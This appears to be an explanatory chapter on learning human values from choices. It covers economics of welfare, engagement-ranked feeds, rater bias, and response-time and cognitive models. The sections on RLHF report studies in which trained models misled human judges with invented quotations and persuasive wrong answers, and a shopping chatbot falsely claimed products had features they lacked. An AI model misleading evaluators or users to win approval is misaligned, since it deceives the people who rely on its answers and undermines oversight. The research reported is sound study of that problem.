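Many choices are hard to interpret, and economists who advise on savings or health have to decide which ones to trust as evidence of what people want. They distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain what a person does, from stated preferences, what the person says they want. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) adds normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. No one can observe these directly, and the nearest substitute is what someone decides after gaining information and experience and taking time to think.

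### One pension plan, four enrolment rates

Beshears and colleagues report on four American companies that changed how new employees joined their retirement savings plans. Six months after starting work, 25% to 43% of employees were members when they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% when the company enrolled everyone who did not opt out. Laibson (2010), a co-author of that study, gives rates for a typical company after a year. The last column adds the value of joining, relative to not joining, that a Boltzmann model with β = 1 would infer.

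| How employees join | Members | Inferred value of joining |
|---|---|---|
| They have to sign up | 40% | −0.41 |
| They only have to tick a box | 50% | 0 |
| They have to say yes or no | 70% | 0.85 |
| The company enrols them unless they opt out | 90% | 2.20 |

The model can fit each rate perfectly, but the four values cannot all be what the plan is worth to the employees. Surveys suggest that the lowest rate is misleading. At one company, two-thirds of respondents said they were saving too little, and a third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Inertia also keeps people in a plan they never chose, so the highest rate may be misleading too. The 70% rate has the advantage of coming from people who had to make a decision.

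Beshears and colleagues list five circumstances in which choices are a poor guide to people's interests: when people accept a default, when the options are complicated, when they have little experience, when someone is marketing to them, and when costs and benefits fall at different times. Credit card fees illustrate the effect of inexperience. New cardholders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee makes someone a third less likely to pay it again the next month. A system that learned preferences only from new customers might infer that they were willing to pay $30 to settle a bill late.

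### Deciding which choices to trust

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) defines welfare by choice itself and avoids claims about true preferences. It separates what a person gets from "ancillary conditions", such as the default or the time of the decision, which may affect the choice but should not affect how anyone evaluates the result. Roughly, option A is better for a person than option B if the person never chooses B when A is available, whatever the conditions. If someone joins a pension plan under every arrangement, joining is better for them. If they join only when the company enrols them, the rule does not rank joining against not joining.

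This ranking never runs in a circle, even when a person's choices between pairs do. When all the options in the circle are on offer, the person has to pick one, and that option can't rank below any of the others. However, the rule suits people who make the same choice whenever the conditions are the same. Someone who follows the Boltzmann model will eventually choose every option, so a learner would have to replace "never" with a threshold for how rarely an option is chosen.

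To settle more cases, Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices that people made while misperceiving their options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, but no one infers that they want to be hit by a car. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice that was made in a suspect situation and contradicts the same person's choices in better ones. In the case of addiction, they argue from neuroscience that cues associated with a drug disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward. Choices that an addicted person makes away from those cues, such as a commitment in advance, are then the better guide to what that person wants.

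It is harder to tell what people want on reflection when they are tempted but misperceive nothing. Alice, in the earlier example, preferred the café when she set out and the doughnut when she reached the shop door. One analyst may trust the earlier preference because it was free of temptation, and another may trust the later one because only someone close to the doughnut can appreciate it. Bernheim and Rangel think that choices alone cannot settle which preference should count. Asking Alice does not help, because her answer is another choice made at a distance from the doughnut. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour is not enough to separate values from biases leads to the same conclusion.

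### What Twitter users engaged with and what they said they wanted

Social media companies mostly rank posts by predicted engagement, such as whether a user will reply or linger. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with the newest posts first. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether users also said they preferred the posts this ranking selected.

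In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the ranked tweets differed from the newest ones.

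| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the tweet's author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, from the other side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |

Engagement was therefore some guide to what people wanted, since they liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall. But they liked the ranked political tweets slightly less. Both differences in stated preference are much smaller than the difference in anger. Some participants may also have said they disliked tweets they enjoyed because that seemed the respectable answer, which a survey cannot rule out.

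Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see, of the roughly twenty collected. This feed contained less anger and hostility, but mostly because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the opponents stayed about the same. People might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side, but the pool was small and the engagement-based ranking had selected half of it. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study recorded their feeds at only one moment, so it could not show how a different ranking would change what people post.

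### How more use can bring less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away. The platform in their model aims only to make users happy, so any harm comes from misreading behaviour rather than from greed.

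In one model, each user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth v on average, and viewing it means giving up W, the value of doing something else. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability q. Each item also has a probability p of triggering the impulsive self, which goes straight to the next item whether or not the reflective self wants to.

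The reflective self is interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average. The impulsive self then holds the user for another p/(1 − p) items, which are worth nothing and still cost W each. This gives

Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and does not open it if the expected benefit is negative. The table shows a worked example with v = 1.6 and W = 1.

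| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Harder still | 0.80 | 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| Slightly harder again | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length cannot tell the second row from the third, although one change helped the user and the other harmed them. If the platform keeps making content harder to put down, sessions lengthen until the user gets no benefit from them, and then the user abruptly leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p changes, the user gets no benefit from the longest sessions. When compelling items are also more valuable, use and benefit rise together at first and diverge later.

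The model explains how people's choices can diverge from what they want on reflection, but it includes no data on how often this happens. It assumes that users correctly predict their average benefit, so they leave before the app makes them worse off. Someone who overestimated the benefit would keep using the app even though it made them worse off. The model also treats the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, a judgment that Bernheim and Rangel say we can't derive from choices.

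### Confident answers and missed errors

When annotators judge language models, mistaken belief is often a bigger problem than impulse. Someone who prefers an answer because it seems accurate would probably change their mind on learning that it was wrong. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how much style affects such judgments. They gave chatbots hidden instructions to answer cautiously or authoritatively, then asked online workers to mark errors and told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the chatbot refused the request.

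| Style of answer | Workers marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers marked factual errors three times as often in cautious answers as in authoritative ones, although the researchers found half as many errors in the cautious answers. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, and they acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. Still, the gap between the workers' and researchers' error rates is large and widens as the style becomes more confident.

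In a separate test, one group of workers scored 900 answers for overall quality and another marked ten kinds of error in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Quality scores also correlated with assertiveness scores (0.68), though this may be partly because better answers sound more assured. A reward model trained on such scores would learn to reward confidence along with quality. These choices are suspect in Bernheim and Rangel's terms, because the workers misperceived what they were choosing between.

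### Training a model to win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured what happens when a language model trains on imperfect approval. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer about a long story and gave 10 students ten minutes to judge each computer program. The judges saw output from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. For the stories, they trained one model with a reward model built for that task and another with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests.

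| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. After training, the model supported wrong answers with invented quotations and more consistent arguments. Its wrong programs were harder to read but passed the judges' own tests.

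A later check of the code undermines part of this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models never saw the story, so they could reward a persuasive argument but could not check it against the text. The language model saw only the beginning of each story. In about 86% to 88% of cases, that beginning lacked the information needed to answer, so the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance.

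Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic for human evaluation. Many annotators do work with limited information, but this was an extreme case, and the paper did not mention it. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the study with human judges, so the finding that people approved more wrong answers stands for the models those people judged. They also accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead. The two groups disagree about how strong that incentive is when a model can earn approval by being right. In the one test that compares conditions with and without access to the facts, access made a large difference.

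### Judging advice after seeing the result

Another way to correct mistaken approval is to ask for it later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise shoppers, diners and students choosing courses. The chatbot can see each product's features, which are hidden from the shopper. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks a required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. For a shopper who needs an 8K television, paying $1,000 for one scores 0.8 if the cheapest costs $800.

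When the chatbot trained on ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while the true score fell below zero. In one example, it claimed that two televisions had 8K screens when neither did. When it trained on ratings given after a simulated purchase, satisfaction and the true score rose together.

When shoppers rate the chatbot immediately after the conversation, they have to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot's claims shape that prediction. If they rate it after seeing a simulated result instead, the chatbot cannot improve its rating by encouraging false hopes, because the result depends on what they buy and not on what the chatbot said about it. The simulation may still contain mistakes.

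An AI model played the shopper and gave the ratings during training, so the rise in satisfaction doesn't measure how satisfied people were. Liang and colleagues also ran an online study, in which people who used the chatbots trained on delayed ratings made better choices and were more satisfied. The method suits purchases because the buyer soon learns whether the product meets a definite need. Career advice may take decades to judge, and by then it may have changed what the person values. Rating advice by a single result can also reward bad advice that happened to turn out well, like the winning lottery ticket in the earlier example, so the learner would need to average over many simulated results.

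### The case for leaving choices alone

Many economists distrust stated preferences because, unlike choices, they have no consequences for the person stating them. Answers also depend on the wording of the question, as the evidence from annotators showed. Beshears and colleagues reply that people can act, as well as speak, to make an impression, and that it would be strange to infer someone's interests without considering their own view of them. They don't take self-reports at face value, but they think a good model should explain both what people say and what they do.

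Bernheim argues that measuring well-being directly has serious conceptual difficulties of its own. Bernheim and Rangel would override a person's choices only when most of those choices are suspect, as with people who have severe dementia or very young children. Even then, they would take guidance from the choices of similar people whose judgment is unimpaired.

Beshears and colleagues are more willing to talk about people's true interests, but just as wary of acting on them. If they had to choose between government paternalism and consumer autonomy, they would choose autonomy. They think governments should give advice only when several measures of people's interests agree, and should leave people free to ignore it. Automatic pension enrolment does fairly well by this standard, because most employees join when they have to decide, many say they save too little, and anyone can opt out. Ranking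 political tweets by stated preference does less well, because what people say they want conflicts with what they do. When measures conflict, Beshears and colleagues want the authorities to withdraw. A platform has to show users something, so it cannot fully withdraw, but it can let them choose the ranking, as Twitter did by giving them the option to see the newest tweets first.

### Are preferences the wrong target?

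Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to matching preferences at all, even well-measured ones. They argue that a ranking of options leaves out the meaning of the values behind it. If someone visits a sick friend instead of going to a concert, the ranking shows that they preferred the visit, but not whether they acted from affection or duty. Some values may also have no common scale. The reader who stayed torn between two essays after an editor improved one of them may have found them impossible to compare, rather than equally good. Expected utility theory also does not rule out unacceptable preferences, so a person who consistently enjoys cruelty can satisfy it.

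Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should meet standards suited to their social role, rather than aim to satisfy people's preferences, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. For example, a tutor who writes a pupil's essay for them may satisfy the pupil's preference and still be a bad tutor.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) extends the criticism to changes of mind. Preferences show what a person concluded but not why, so a system learning from them cannot tell moral progress from arbitrary change. Someone might give up meat after thinking about farm animals or after seeing a clever advertisement, and the record of their meals would be the same. The paper concedes that preference models can technically include concern for others and social norms, but argues that they explain both badly, for example by treating a norm as something people just enjoy following.

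A 2026 reply, *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, agrees that matching preferences is the wrong goal but questions whether negotiation is the remedy. If some of the parties hold harmful values, negotiation may end up endorsing them. It proposes a minimum standard that no one can negotiate away, and accepts that this would rule out many of people's actual preferences. Someone would have to set that minimum and justify it to the people it overrules, as the economists demand of any paternalist. Negotiation does not avoid the problem either, because agreeing to a standard is itself a choice that the agenda and the wording of the proposals can affect.

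Whatever the standard, developers who rely on human judges still need a model of how those judges decide whether an answer meets it. Hosking and colleagues asked workers to judge factual accuracy, not to report what they liked, and told them where to check. The workers still missed most of the errors in authoritative-sounding answers.

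## Do more realistic models of choice learn values better?

A more realistic choice model might predict people's choices better, recover the values behind them better, or both. In the delivery game, the regret model did both. BEAST and the mixture of theories predicted choices between gambles well, but they were not tested on recovering the gamblers' values. The Boltzmann policy distribution predicted the cooks' actions better than the Boltzmann model did, but it was given their goal. Newer proposals draw on the rules of thumb people use, the time they take to decide, and language models trained on records of psychology experiments.

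### Scoring options by rules of thumb

People who decide which of two patients should get a kidney often simplify. Some count a patient's dependents only as "none" or "any". Others tally the features that favour each patient and pick the one with more. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a choice model that can learn such rules. In the first stage, a learned rule h turns each feature of a patient into points. In the second, a fixed rule such as Bradley-Terry compares the totals:

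P(patient 1 over patient 2) = σ( Σ hᵢ(x₁ᵢ) − Σ hᵢ(x₂ᵢ) )

Here x₁ᵢ is the value of feature i for patient 1. If every rule is linear, so that each extra dependent adds the same number of points, the model is ordinary logistic regression.

A linear score cannot represent a threshold, because it gives each additional dependent the same number of points. Suppose someone picks a patient with one dependent over a patient with none 90% of the time, but is evenly split between patients with one and two dependents. If the data contain equal numbers of both comparisons, the best linear fit is 0.85 points per dependent, which predicts that the person will pick the patient with more dependents 70% of the time in both cases. A learned rule can match both rates by giving 0 points for no dependents and 2.2 for one or more.

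The linear score makes worse errors in cases that were not in its training data. It gives a patient with four dependents 2.5 points more than a patient with one. If each extra year of life is worth 0.2 points, the patient with one dependent would need to gain nearly 13 more years from the transplant than the other patient to score equally. But the person whose choices trained the model would favour whichever patient gained more years.

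Cousins and colleagues derive their model from axioms about choices between two options:

1. The order in which the options appear does not matter.
2. The rate at which A beats C follows, by some continuous formula, from the rates at which A beats B and B beats C.
3. For any option and any probability between 0 and 1, some other option would produce that choice rate.
4. The effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each one alone.
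5. As a looser alternative to the fourth axiom, certain "context" features may alter how the others count.

They call the second axiom weak transitivity, although it differs from the weak stochastic transitivity that Tversky tested. They describe it as weaker than classical assumptions because, on its own, it does not presuppose a single underlying score. However, they prove that the first three axioms together imply a single score for each option, with an S-shaped curve applied to the difference between scores.

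The reader torn between two essays would break the second axiom. If one essay has a spelling mistake corrected, the new version nearly always beats the original but still only ties with the rival essay. A far better essay would also nearly always beat the original, but it would beat the rival too. In both cases, the new essay beats the original at the same rate and the original ties with the rival, yet the new essay's rate against the rival differs. The model makes the score more realistic but still assumes that one score is enough.

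### What the kidney decisions show

Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of 15 people in one study and 40 in another, using existing data. Participants chose between patients who differed in features such as dependents, years of life gained and, in the first study, alcohol consumption and past crimes. Each model learned from 70% of a person's choices and predicted the rest. The researchers also simulated five decision-makers who followed rules that people had described in interviews.

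| Model | Study 1 | Study 2 | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Small neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Bradley-Terry baseline | 90% | 78% | 77% |

The two-stage model predicted real people's choices about as well as logistic regression did. In the second study, it beat the Bradley-Terry baseline by 12 points, but that is weak evidence against the logistic formula, because logistic regression, which did almost as well, uses the same formula with a linear score.

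The evidence that the model recovers values better comes from the simulations, where the researchers knew the true rules. One simulated decision-maker gave a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, one to each patient with dependents, and one to each patient who had waited over six years, then added random noise. The learned rules increased at the correct thresholds, above zero dependents and above six years of waiting. Logistic regression could not show these thresholds, but its predictions were almost as accurate (74% against 76%).

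Even here the match is imperfect. Under the simulated rule, a patient who would gain 20 years has a one-point lead over one who would gain 10, and the same lead over one who would gain 5. The patient who would gain 10 years also leads the one who would gain 5 by one point. If each patient has their own score, these two one-point steps have to add up to a two-point gap between gaining 20 years and gaining 5.

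For one real participant, the model learned that any number of dependents counted about the same, and that years of life mattered only for patients with no dependents. This plausibly describes how that person decided, and is more useful than a list of weights. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that user studies still need to test whether people understand and trust such descriptions. They also say that their axioms describe an ideal way of deciding, which people's actual choices may not follow.

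### What response times add

A choice shows which option someone prefers but not how strongly. People tend to decide faster when the preference is strong, and psychologists model this with drift-diffusion. In this model, evidence accumulates in a person's mind as a random walk that drifts towards the better option. The drift rate v is the difference in value between the options. The person chooses when the evidence reaches a boundary, at +b for one option or −b for the other. A cautious person has a larger b. The model gives

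P(A over B) = σ(2 × b × v)

Average decision time = (b / v) × tanh(b × v)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. When v is zero, the average time is b². Anyone who ignores the times is left with the Bradley-Terry model. With b at 1, the two formulas give these values:

| Strength of preference (v) | Chooses the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
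| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

When the strength of preference rises from 2 to 4, the choices hardly change, but the decision time halves. If choices count as +1 for A and −1 for B, dividing the average choice by the average time gives v exactly when b is 1.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses this ratio to find a person's favourite option with fewer questions. Response times helped most when preferences were strong and added little when they were weak. In *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025), Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis extend the method to neural networks. They prove that, for linear rewards, the error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when only choices are used, but polynomially when response times are included.

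Both papers tested their methods on simulated decisions. The 2024 paper fitted drift-diffusion models to three datasets of human choices and response times, then used the fitted models to simulate answers to the questions. Sawarni and colleagues used real images, but generated the preferences with an existing reward model and the response times with the drift-diffusion formula. The results show how much response times would help if people followed the formula.

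### Response times from real annotators

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) make a weaker assumption in *ResponseRank*. They rank comparisons by speed within a group, such as one annotator's answers, and train the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the faster ones. They therefore never compare a slow reader's times with a fast reader's. On simulated data, the method matched Bradley-Terry using 61% to 83% as many comparisons.

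The researchers then tried it on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language-model answers, with four judgments for each pair. Response times did not help. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the annotation task hid the signal, because workers also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices. Reading two long answers also takes far longer than choosing between two snacks, so most of the recorded time may be unrelated to the strength of the preference.

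Other signals of strength gave mixed results. Ranking comparisons by how far the four annotators agreed raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points. Using the annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference raised it by 0.6 points, a gain that could easily be due to chance. However, measuring agreement requires four judgments per comparison, and four people who each slightly prefer A can agree as completely as four who strongly prefer it.

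In the kidney studies, a drift-diffusion model that used response times predicted 89% and 88% of choices, no better than logistic regression without them.

### Recovering an average preference

Response times might be more valuable for recovering what a whole population wants. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A with a strength of 1, and 40% prefer B with a strength of 3. With b at 1, people choose A about 53% of the time, although the average preference favours B by 0.6. They would also choose A about 53% of the time if everyone preferred it very slightly. Choices alone cannot distinguish these cases, even with unlimited data, but response times can. In the first case, people who choose B take about half as long on average as those who choose A (0.40 against 0.76), while in the second everyone takes about the same time.

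Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, turn this into a method that works even if each anonymous annotator makes only one choice. They derive a weight for every response time so that the weighted average of the choices equals the average preference. The weights depend on b, which they estimate mainly from the fastest responses. They prove that their estimate of the average preference approaches the true value as the data grow, if everyone follows the drift-diffusion model with the same b.

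They tested the method on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one after 1 to 365 days. The target was the average of 98 Bradley-Terry fits, one for each person. From 5,000 anonymous choices with response times, the method recovered the relative weights on money and delay with a cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match. With choices alone, the similarity levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. These figures correspond to errors in direction of about 4 and 6.5 degrees, so the improvement is real but small. The target itself came from choices and the Bradley-Terry model, so the test could not show whether either method found what people valued.

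*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, also reports that response times improved predictions in an experiment on choices over time.

It is a strong assumption that all annotators share the same boundary b. Kaufmann and colleagues remove differences in speed between annotators, whereas Echenique and colleagues use them as evidence of who cares more. If some people are simply quicker, Echenique and colleagues' method gives their preferences extra weight. For example, an annotator who clicks on the longer answer without reading would appear to prefer it strongly. Echenique and colleagues discuss ways to relax the assumption and point out that recording response times costs almost nothing, but standard preference datasets for language models do not include response times.

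### Centaur

One attempt at a more realistic model of choice replaces the formula with a language model. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text, including more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, to predict each response from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far. Fine-tuning added parameters equal to 0.15% of the original model's size and took about five days on one processor.

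The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. The table gives each model's log loss, where lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
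| Familiar task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

These losses mean that, for new participants, Centaur typically assigned a probability of 0.64 to the choice a person made, while the cognitive models assigned 0.57. Centaur did better than the specialised model in all but one of the experiments for which such a model was available. Its uncertainty about each choice also accounted for more of the variation in people's response times than the cognitive models' uncertainty did, although the researchers had trained it only on choices.

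### Is prediction a theory?

Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that it leads away from such a theory, towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly disputes that a model that matches human behaviour can be assumed to match human mental processes. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues supported the objection with examples in *Centaur: A Model Without a Theory* (2025), reporting that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, where people manage about seven, and could produce reaction times of one millisecond.

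Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur follows task instructions. When they removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to give the same answer every time, Centaur still predicted participants' original choices well in some tasks, apparently because it can pick up patterns in earlier answers. This is a legitimate way to predict people, who do repeat themselves. But it is a serious weakness in a choice model for value learning, which has to predict how choices would change if the rewards changed.

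The original paper anticipates part of this criticism. Its tests on new stories, tasks and subjects are evidence against simple memorisation. It also proposes using Centaur to guide the development of theories, and includes a case study. According to Pirolli, Binz and colleagues toned down their claim to have built the first unified model of cognition when the paper appeared in a journal in 2025. These points support Centaur as a scientific tool but do not explain its superhuman memory.

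Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, tried to explain choices as well as predict them. They trained a smaller language model on choices13k to write out its reasoning and then predict the share of people who would choose each gamble, rewarding it more for closer predictions. Its mean squared error was 0.0148, compared with 0.0155 for a version trained in Centaur's style, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The mixture of theories had achieved 0.0113 in its original study, so a specialised model still predicted choices between gambles more accurately.

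The model's written reasoning mentioned expected values, attitudes to risk and psychological biases. When Zhu and colleagues trained the model on artificial choices that always maximised expected value, its reasoning changed to match, which is a good sign that the explanations reflect the data. The explanations could still be plausible stories that don't describe how anyone actually thought, and people themselves can justify choices they never made.

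None of these tests measures whether Centaur can identify what people wanted. Centaur could predict that a commuter will take the longer route tomorrow without indicating whether the commuter likes that route or takes it out of habit.

### Language models that expect people to be rational

Developers also use language models without special training to simulate users and annotators. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Ryan Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this practice by asking models including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B to predict or simulate people's choices between gambles. The models' answers were closer to expected value theory, in which people always take the gamble with the higher average payout, than to people's actual choices.

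The models did much better at inferring preferences from choices as human observers do. Their inferences correlated strongly with those of human participants, who also tend to assume that others act rationally. A language model can therefore seem to understand people, because it makes similar assumptions about them to those they make about one another, and still predict their behaviour badly.

The models in that study are several generations old, so its results cannot show how far current models share the bias. The success of fine-tuned GPT-4o on lotteries described in words suggests that training on human choices can reduce it. But developers who test a value-learning method on simulated people without first comparing them with real ones still risk overrating methods that assume rational choice, because the simulated people may be too rational.

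### When realism makes values harder to recover

A richer model usually needs more data. Suppose patients have five features with six levels each. A linear score has five weights to learn. Giving each feature its own rule raises the total to 25 values, because one level of each feature serves as the zero point. If one feature, the context feature, can change how the other four count, the total can reach 125. Cousins and colleagues limited this growth by allowing at most one context feature and requiring each rule to move in a single direction as the feature's level rises.

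More data will not help a more realistic model learn values if the parts added to the model can explain the same choices as the reward. In the earlier example of peanuts in flashy packaging, if 73% of shoppers choose them over a plain bag, a Bradley-Terry model infers that the flashy bag is worth 1 point more. A more realistic model adds a term for how much the packaging attracts attention, but then the 1 point could come entirely from value, entirely from attention, or from 2 points of attention minus 1 of value. All three versions predict the same choices, so neither a larger sample nor a lower log loss on held-out data can distinguish between them.

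A developer can separate the terms with a different kind of evidence, such as choices between the same peanuts in identical bags. If the split falls to 50–50, the packaging explains the whole difference. The developer still has to assume that shoppers do not value attractive packaging for its own sake, which is a judgment about what counts as a bias.

A more realistic model of choice can make the reward function easier to identify. The drift-diffusion model is more detailed than Bradley-Terry, yet it can recover an average preference that choices alone cannot, because it also uses response times. The regret model is more detailed than partial return but easier to identify, because its predicted choices depend on the constant that partial return leaves undetermined. In both cases, the extra detail ties the reward function to something researchers can observe. By contrast, adding a free bias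 term and fitting it to the same choices lets the model explain them by bias instead of reward.
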